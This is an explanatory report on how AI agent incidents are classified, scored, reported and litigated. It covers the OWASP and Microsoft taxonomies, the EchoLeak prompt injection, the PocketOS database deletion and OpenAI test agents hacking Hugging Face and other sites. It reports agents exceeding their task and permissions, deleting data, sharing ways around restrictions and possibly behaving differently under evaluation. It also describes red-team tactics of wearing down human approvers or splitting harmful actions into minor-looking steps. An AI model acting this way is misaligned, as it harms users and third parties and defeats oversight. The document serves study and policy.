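OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, released a Top 10 for agents in December 2025. Kumar and colleagues turned its headings into rules about the evidence needed for each label, which in simplified form are:

1. **Agent goal hijack:** hostile instructions redirect the agent.
2. **Tool misuse and exploitation:** the agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, but within its permissions.
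3. **Identity and privilege abuse:** the event involves misuse of credentials or inherited permissions.
4. **Supply chain vulnerabilities:** a plugin, model or other component is hostile or compromised.
5. **Unexpected code execution:** code runs where it should not be able to, or the agent escapes its sandbox.
6. **Memory and context poisoning:** corrupted stored information affects later decisions.
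7. **Insecure communication between agents:** somebody forges, intercepts or alters a message in transit.
8. **Cascading failures:** a fault spreads beyond where it started.
9. **Exploitation of human trust:** a person relies on wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful step.
10. **Rogue agents:** an agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its authorised scope, including when an attacker operates it.

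*AgentDoG* criticises flat lists like this one. The list mixes causes (hostile instructions), actions (tool misuse) and patterns of consequences (cascades), so a single event can fit several headings. When Kumar and colleagues applied it to the 451 records within its scope, 350 of them (78%) received more than one label.

OWASP built its list of ten agent risks from the judgement of hundreds of contributors and reviewers, and used real events as illustrations. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, say these "are not theoretical risks". They give examples for six of the ten headings, but none for privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascades or human trust. Replit's deletion, their example of a rogue agent, is the only example that plainly involved no attacker. OWASP (2025) also presented several of the main threats as ways for attackers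 to subvert agents. The list is a good guide to what a security team should defend against, but its order and headings do not show how often each problem occurs.

### Microsoft's red-team taxonomy

Microsoft published its first taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. It covered both safety and security failures, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), and was based mainly on interviews and experts' analysis of what could go wrong. The second version, presented in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), has more evidence behind it because it draws on a year of work by the company's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

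The new version adds seven failure modes:

- tampering with the plugins and tools an agent relies on;
- hostile instructions that look like part of the task and redirect the agent's goal;
- one agent claiming false permissions to another;
- instructions hidden in what an agent sees on a screen;
- misleading information planted early in a session;
- abuse of the standard connections between agents and tools;
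- disclosure of how the agent works internally.

Microsoft's red team succeeded most consistently at getting around human approval. It wore people down with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. This fits Anthropic's finding that few testers refused a dangerous command. But Microsoft describes the frequency only as "very high" and gives no counts. Even with counts, the results would not show how often this happens in everyday use, because the team chose its own attacks.

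These findings come from deployed systems, so they are stronger evidence than threat analysis alone. They are still weak evidence about failures that involve no adversary, because the testers played the adversary. Microsoft's definition of planted information, for instance, requires an adversary. It does not cover the clinic's agent opening the wrong branch's calendar at the start of a session, although that mistake affects every later step in much the same way.

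The overlap between Microsoft's taxonomy and OWASP's list does not independently confirm either one. Leaders of Microsoft's red team reviewed the OWASP list, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's earlier work.

### Why trigger and outcome need separate fields

The Microsoft 365 Copilot leak mentioned earlier is called EchoLeak. The attack worked if Copilot retrieved the hostile email while answering a request from the user, even if the user never clicked on the email. Kumar and colleagues cite a paper that describes EchoLeak as a "real-world" exploit, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues use it as their example of goal hijack. Both descriptions are consistent with the registry's label, "demonstrated", because neither implies that a customer suffered harm.

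Unlike EchoLeak, the Replit deletion involved no attacker and caused realised harm. Some attacks do cause harm, and some failures involve neither an attacker nor harm. Of the registry's 110 records of attacks in the wild, 18 caused no realised harm, and five failures with no adversary also caused none. A single field for "security incident" would hide these differences. Someone deciding whether to build a filter for hostile text needs to know what triggered each failure, while an insurer calculating past losses needs to know the outcome and would record no loss for EchoLeak.

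Research demonstrations can also have either outcome. In one demonstration, code controlled by the researchers ran on the computers of 16 users who had not consented. Kumar and colleagues record this as realised harm.

Separate fields also help when new facts emerge. If investigators found that a thief had used EchoLeak, the registry's rules would allow a second record for the thefts, as long as the thefts had their own source. The record of the original demonstration would still be labelled correctly.

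### Careless and malicious owners

Chocron and colleagues start by sorting failures according to the intent of the person who deployed the agent. This suits their aim of tracing agents to their owners, because malicious owners will try to hide, unlike most careless ones.

One classification groups accidents by source and deliberate abuse by target. In an agent-side failure, the agent might, for example, misread a goal. In an operator-side failure, the operator might, for example, choose the wrong permission. In an environment-side failure, outside content redirects the agent. Abuse has five kinds of target: computer systems, individuals, groups, shared resources and other AI systems. The categories come from threat analysis, supported by published reports and hypothetical examples.

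This scheme's "unintentional" category can include harm caused by an adversary. Prompt injection belongs there because the agent's owner did not want the harm, even though an attacker did. The categories for unintentional and intentional harm are also hard to compare. When a price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's website, the incident is an operator-side failure if it was a mistake and an attack on a system if the agent's owner intended it. The company might not know which label to use, because its logs could look identical in both cases.

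### Four cases under four schemes

Wang and colleagues chose the labels for PocketOS, the AWS outage and the attack on the Matplotlib maintainer. Chocron and colleagues describe the Hugging Face intrusion as unintentional. The other entries in this table come from applying the published rules to the known facts.

| Case | Breakdown (Wang and colleagues) | Registry fields (Kumar and colleagues) | OWASP headings | Owner's intent (Chocron and colleagues) |
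|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No timely intervention | Agent acted; no adversary; realised | Privilege abuse | Unintentional; agent-side and operator-side |
| AWS outage | Overextension of authority | Agent acted, but debatable; no adversary; realised | Privilege abuse or tool misuse | Unintentional; operator-side by Amazon's account |
| Attack on the maintainer | Boundary violation | Agent acted, but debatable; probably no adversary; realised | Rogue agent | Unintentional, unless the operator ordered it |
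| Hugging Face intrusion | Boundary violation, if a test qualifies | Agent acted; no adversary; realised | Privilege abuse, unexpected code execution and rogue agent | Unintentional |

**PocketOS.** The label "no timely intervention" fits because the deletion took nine seconds, and OWASP's "privilege abuse" fits because the agent used a token that Crane had never given it. OWASP's "tool misuse" is harder to judge because it requires the agent to have stayed within its permissions. Railway's server allowed the token to delete the volume, so the label applies if the server's permissions count, but not if Crane's do.

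Wang and colleagues list the AWS outage under a different failure mode from PocketOS, but mostly because they use each incident to illustrate one mode. Their coders could assign several modes to an incident, and the PocketOS token, which was meant for web addresses but could also delete a database, looks like overextended authority too. The more important disagreement is about the source of failure, shown in the last column. Amazon's explanation makes the outage an operator-side failure, while the newspaper's account points to an agent-side one, so recording it in a database that allows only one source would mean choosing between the two accounts.

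If the agent's operator secretly ordered the post attacking the maintainer, the last column changes from an accident to deliberate abuse of an individual, and the registry's trigger changes to misuse. OWASP's label stays the same, because its "rogue agents" include those that an attacker operates. This makes the label easier to apply while the facts are disputed, but it doesn't show whether the operator ordered the post, which is what people most want to know.

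The Hugging Face intrusion may not qualify for the first scheme, because Wang and colleagues study deployed agents and these agents were in a test. It is also hard to classify in the registry. Hugging Face was attacked, but no outsider triggered the attack, so "no adversary" is probably the correct label. That label puts a break-in involving about 700 agents in the same class as Baude's deleted lecture notes. The class is useful for choosing defences, since a filter for hostile text would have prevented neither event, but it doesn't indicate how serious each one was.

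### Overlapping labels and missing facts

Most failures have several causes, so one event can reasonably have several labels. This overlap causes problems when people add up the labels or rank them. The 451 registry records within OWASP's scope carry 964 OWASP labels, about 2.1 each. Kumar and colleagues assigned many of these using rules based on other fields in the records, so they warn against using the totals to rank risks. Allowing only one label per event would make the totals add up, but the label for the PocketOS case would then leave out either the token or the agent's guess.

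A more serious problem is that the records often lack the facts needed to choose a label. The agent's tool access is unknown for all 487 records in the registry. The registry's fields for the agent's authority, whether anyone could reverse the action, and the size of the financial loss were too incomplete to analyse. Wang and colleagues found that the two databases they used do not record how many actions the agent took after the last human input, whether there was an approval point, or who was harmed.

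Knowing what an agent had permission to do and whether its actions could be reversed would help most to prevent a repeat, as the deletion cases show. These facts are hard to record accurately because early reports can be wrong, as they were about PocketOS's data. Databases therefore need to record who supplied each fact and when somebody last checked it.

Recording the basic facts of each event would be more useful than agreeing on one set of labels. If a database recorded the request, the credential, the agent's actions, the approval points and the recovery, anyone could sort the events under any of these schemes and revise the labels later. However, companies hold most of this information, and some of it would show attackers how a system works.

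### Harm from many agents together

The schemes work best when a single agent does something wrong. Wang and colleagues exclude failures that happen entirely between agents unless the consequences reach people. OWASP has headings for communication and cascades, but the registry applies the communication heading only when somebody has tampered with a message. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly sent each other genuine messages. Microsoft's new failure mode for trust between agents also starts with a compromised agent.

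Common exposure is even harder to classify. If 500 trading agents sell at once because they share a faulty model, no failure has spread from one agent to another, so "cascading failures" is a poor fit. Chocron and colleagues list market manipulation under deliberate abuse but have no matching category for an unintended crash.

The reports that overwhelmed the curl project may also involve no faulty action to classify, since each may have come from a different person acting in good faith, and many were useful. *AgentDoG* does have suitable names for the harm, including damage to shared resources and to the wider information environment. But its method examines one agent's run at a time, so if each report is acceptable, every run could pass.

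A separate record for the combined event would help, with fields for the number of agents, their owners, and the models and services they shared. Curators would need to keep the individual records and link them to the combined one to avoid counting the same harm twice. They would still have to judge which agents belong to one event, particularly when the owners don't know of each other.

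## How severity and responsibility are assessed

Assessors have to judge the severity of an event separately, because the type of failure doesn't show how serious the event was. Their judgement affects who has to report the event, how quickly they have to report it, and who should be held responsible for it.

### What a severity judgement weighs

An assessment of severity can start with how many people an event harmed and how badly. The clinic's agent would affect far more people if it moved 200 appointments by ten minutes than if it cancelled one urgent scan, but the cancellation could lead to a patient's death.

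Duration and permanence matter too. PocketOS's customers lost their recent bookings for about two days and then got them back. By contrast, a medical record can reach a stranger in a second, and the disclosure can't be undone.

Slow detection makes an event worse because the harm can grow and evidence can disappear. Crane noticed his loss within minutes. Associated Press reports that an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, but OpenAI says it learned of this only in August (Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

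How close an event came to something worse is the hardest part to judge, because it requires estimating what would have happened in slightly different circumstances.

### Two ways of scoring severity

OWASP, the nonprofit behind the Top 10 for agents, also publishes the *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*. Version 0.8, released on 19 March 2026, gives a score from 0 to 10. It starts with a score from CVSS, the scale security teams commonly use for software flaws. The CVSS score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage that would do.

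AIVSS then accounts for features that can make a flaw more dangerous in an agent, such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it has. Spektion lists others, including how predictable the agent is from one run to the next, whether it keeps memory between sessions, and whether it can delegate to other agents or change its own code.

This makes sense for a case like PocketOS. A token that can delete a database is a modest risk in a script that does the same thing every night, but a much greater one when an agent that searches files and chooses its own commands can access it.

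But AIVSS scores a weakness rather than an event, so Crane's token would get the same score whether Railway recovered the data or lost it forever. The underlying CVSS scale is also based on what an attacker could do, which makes it poorly suited to failures that involve no attacker. AIVSS has not yet reached version 1.0, and as far as is publicly known, nobody has checked whether agents with higher scores cause greater losses.

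Syed and colleagues use a simpler research scale that rates failures by how widely the harm could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, how much autonomy the agent had, and whether anyone could detect the problem before it caused harm. They describe their ratings as illustrative and not empirically validated.

All 12 examples rate as "high" or "critical", so the scale does little to separate them. Including autonomy in the scale is also questionable. It may help predict the next failure, but missing a scan harms a patient just as much when a manager approved the cancellation.

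Syed and colleagues also sort uses of agents into four risk tiers. Scheduling is in the "moderate" tier and healthcare is in the "critical" tier, so the clinic's agent could belong in either. The right tier depends on whether the agent reschedules routine check-ups or urgent treatment, which the product's category does not show.

### A recovered deletion and a harmless near miss

On 28 May and 9 June 2026, agents apparently tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. The Associated Press reports that the research lab Transluce found the attempts, called them rudimentary, and notified the government on 28 September. Transluce could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, although they resembled activity by OpenAI's agents. The government found no sign of a compromise. The setting is unconfirmed and the account rests mainly on Transluce's findings, but on the known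 facts this was a near miss that harmed nobody.

The table compares it with the PocketOS deletion on an illustrative scale from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The potential scores show how severe the incidents would have been if PocketOS had never recovered its data and the Canadian attempts had exposed many people's personal records.

| Criterion | PocketOS, actual | Canada, actual | PocketOS, potential | Canada, potential |
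|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Harm to each | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Duration | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Permanence | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Delay before detection | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 11 | 14 |

PocketOS ranks above the Canadian case on actual harm but below it on potential harm. The Canadian case also shows a weakness of adding up scores. It gets three points even though the event had no victims, and late detection matters much less if there was no harm to detect.

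The potential scores don't account for how likely the worse outcome was. Suppose PocketOS had a 20% chance of losing its data for good and the Canadian attempts had a 1% chance of success. The weighted scores would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 11 = 6.2 for PocketOS and 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 14 = 3.1 for Canada, which puts PocketOS first again. The Canadian attempts would rank higher only if their chance of success were above about 29%, which seems far too high for rudimentary attempts.

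These probabilities are guesses, and a company could choose low ones to make its near misses look trivial. But if assessors ignored potential harm, they would learn nothing from near misses. The best compromise is probably to publish actual and potential severity separately, with the reasons for each, instead of combining them in one number.

### Tests with and without an attacker

Developers can also assess an agent before it causes any harm. Many of the best-known safety tests involve an attacker, as do all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent. Syed and colleagues report that a GPT-4 agent followed the hostile instructions in about a quarter of those cases. GPT-4 is an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current agents.

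Such tests leave out the 92 failures in the registry that involved no adversary, 87 of which caused actual harm. Kumar and colleagues say the mechanisms include destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked for. They warn against using the number of records to decide which tests matter most.

To cover this gap, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the recovery process, without any hostile text. The documented cases suggest how:

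- **Workload:** give the agent a real-sized inbox instead of 50 emails, as in Yue's case.
- **State:** leave an outdated file where the agent will find it, as happened at DataTalks.Club.
- **Permissions:** put a token on the machine that can do far more than the task requires.
- **Recovery:** interrupt a command halfway, then check whether the agent correctly reports what it can restore.

A tester can add ambiguous instructions, such as "clean up the old files" in a folder where some files with "old" in their names are still in use.

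Tests of ordinary work are harder to score than attack tests. An agent fails an attack test if it does what the attacker wanted, but whether it fails at ordinary work depends on what the user meant, and two people may read the same request differently. One solution is to include files that no reasonable reading of the request would allow the agent to delete. The tester should then inspect the system itself, since the agent's summary may be wrong. AgentDojo, another set of agent tests, already checks the final state of its practice environment across 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack tests.

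The test also has to measure useful work, because an agent that refuses every task would never delete the wrong file but would be useless. Measuring rare failures takes many runs. If an agent completes 300 independent runs without a wrongful deletion, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a wrongful deletion, and the result would apply only to work similar to the test.

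### What a simulation can show

In September 2026, AISI reported on agents in a fully simulated environment. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The rate for Astra was about 4.6 times as high. A newer, more capable model can therefore be more likely to go beyond its task, and the simulation revealed this before any outsider was hurt. A simulation also lets testers repeat the same situation many times, which the owner of a real website would not allow.

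The 29.2% figure does not show how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking and designed the situation to study this behaviour. OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face break-in suggested that the set-up can make a large difference.

A model might also behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation. The simulated rate could be too high if the model takes fewer risks with real targets, or too low if it behaves well because it expects an evaluation. AISI's experiment with Mythos 5 gives some reason to take simulations seriously, because telling the model that a target was real did not reduce the attacks.

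### Duties to report

The main AI laws on incident reporting apply to the companies that develop the most capable models. Users, toolmakers and hosting companies mostly have no duty under them.

| Rule | In force | Main triggers | Report to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
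| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Certain deaths or injuries; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar to California's | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

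The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A first report is due within two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

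SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most of the failures described so far fall far below that threshold.

Applying these rules to four cases gives very different answers, though no court or regulator has ruled on these readings.

The **PocketOS** incident would probably not be reportable. Crane and Railway did not develop the model, and Anthropic would have to report the incident in the EU only if the loss counted as serious harm to property. Privacy law could still apply. For example, the EU's data protection law can require notice within 72 hours when a company loses personal data, but it would apply here only if it covered PocketOS's business.

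**The AWS outage** would not be reportable under SB 53 either. It happened before the law took effect, injured nobody, and cut off a spending dashboard in mainland China, which is not critical infrastructure.

DseWiki is a borderline case. Anyone could edit the site, so "serious cybersecurity breach" describes the incident poorly, and the harm to property was small. California's rule on deception might apply because the agents shared ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions, but only if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report, but companies can report incidents they have no duty to report.

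The case for a report is strongest for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI learned of its models' role on 20 July, so under the code of practice it would have had five days, until 25 July, to report. It is less clear how this duty applies to the research model, which OpenAI never planned to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. If California's deception rule applied, the deadline would have been 4 August. New York's law, had it been in force, would have required a report within 72 hours, by 23 July. OpenAI announced its role publicly on 21 July, before any of these deadlines.

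The deadlines start when a company learns what happened, so they would not have shortened the nine days between the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's discovery. They also apply to reports to authorities, so even if OpenAI had told every authority in the table, DseWiki's moderator could have gone on deleting pages without knowing whose agents were creating them.

In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, told companies that reporting security incidents was a national security duty and not voluntary. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that no penalty or means of enforcement was specified. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), members discussed no new laws or rules at the task force's first official meeting. One of its leaders is supposed to build a reporting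 system. For now, the reporting requirement looks more like political pressure than a legal duty with a deadline.

### Dividing responsibility

Syed and colleagues warn of an "accountability gap", in which an agent causes harm and nobody can identify a liable party. At PocketOS, the difficulty is that there are several candidates:

- Crane was the **user**, and his firm was the **deploying company**. He chose the agent and left a powerful token where it could find it.
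- Cursor, the **toolmaker**, built the harness and advertised guardrails that did not stop the command.
- Anthropic, the **model developer**, trained the model that produced the deletion request.
- Railway, the **infrastructure provider**, made the token's scope unclear and allowed immediate deletion through its older API.

A reasonable approach is to hold each party responsible for what it controlled and could have foreseen. Crane could have removed the token from his machine, but he could not have retrained the model. Anthropic could not have known the token was there. Railway was in the best position to protect many customers at once, because a single change to its API delayed deletions for all of them. It therefore seems fair to assign Railway a large share of the responsibility for how serious the loss became, even though it did not choose the deletion.

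Who pays depends partly on contracts, as well as on the earlier test of causation. A driver who arrived to find no booking had a contract with the rental firm, not with Anthropic or Railway. The driver might complain to the rental firm, which might claim against PocketOS, which might claim against its own suppliers. A contract at any point in this chain can limit what the next company owes, so whoever bears the loss may not be the one who could most easily have prevented it.

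Responsibility is much less divided when a developer tests its own model. OpenAI built the model, ran the agents, set their permissions and switched off the filters before the Hugging Face break-in. Responsibility is more divided in cases involving the testing company Irregular. Google confirmed in September 2026 that Gemini had hacked three companies during Irregular's tests. According to the Associated Press, the model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Irregular was responsible for the test environment, Google for the model, and the victims perhaps for weak security, although exposing a password does not give others permission to use it.

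Jay Clayton, who heads the US task force, says an agent's independence does not excuse its developer. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of products that hack websites (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*). Holding developers responsible would put the cost on the company that knows most about the model and can change it for everyone. It would also spare victims from proving exactly what went wrong. But if developers had to pay for every failure, customers would have less reason to limit an agent's permissions, and developers might withdraw useful tools.

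The alternative is to ask whether a company took reasonable care. California makes this kind of argument in its complaint against OpenAI. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI replies that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. Common practice is relevant to what counts as reasonable care, but a whole industry can be careless. Johnson also reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them.

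### Investigations in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). On 14 October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*.

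The subpoenas ask for marketing materials as well as records of incidents and safeguards. This would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they knew. According to an unnamed source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency also plans to seek testimony from top executives. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it does not show that either company broke the law.

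State attorneys general started earlier, in August, when 15 of them told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). ITWeb reports that more than 20 have also asked Congress to regulate large AI models. Some of the official statements are imprecise. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes an experimental model that OpenAI "released" in July, but the agents were taking an internal test.

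California went furthest by suing OpenAI on 16 November. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than the company had disclosed publicly. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance (a danger to the public at large). It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation.

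California sued OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and co-operated with the attorney general. The court has not yet ruled on either side's claims.

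### The Australian inquiry

Australia's case shows that a minor incident can still matter. The Medicare portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the hack minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. But OpenAI discovered the breach in August and didn't tell the government until September, through a public email inbox.

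OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The company admitted that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. The government's own handling has also drawn attention, and emails and text messages show delays and worries in Canberra (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

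In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review. It plans mandatory reporting and a regulator that can test models and impose large penalties, with a bill due in parliament in 2027. It is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. Companies that report by the deadline would get some protection from penalties, which should reduce the temptation to hide failures or avoid looking for them. The government has not yet said what the deadline would be.

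OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences in Australia for the Medicare breach. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. That does not settle whether existing law covered what the agent did.
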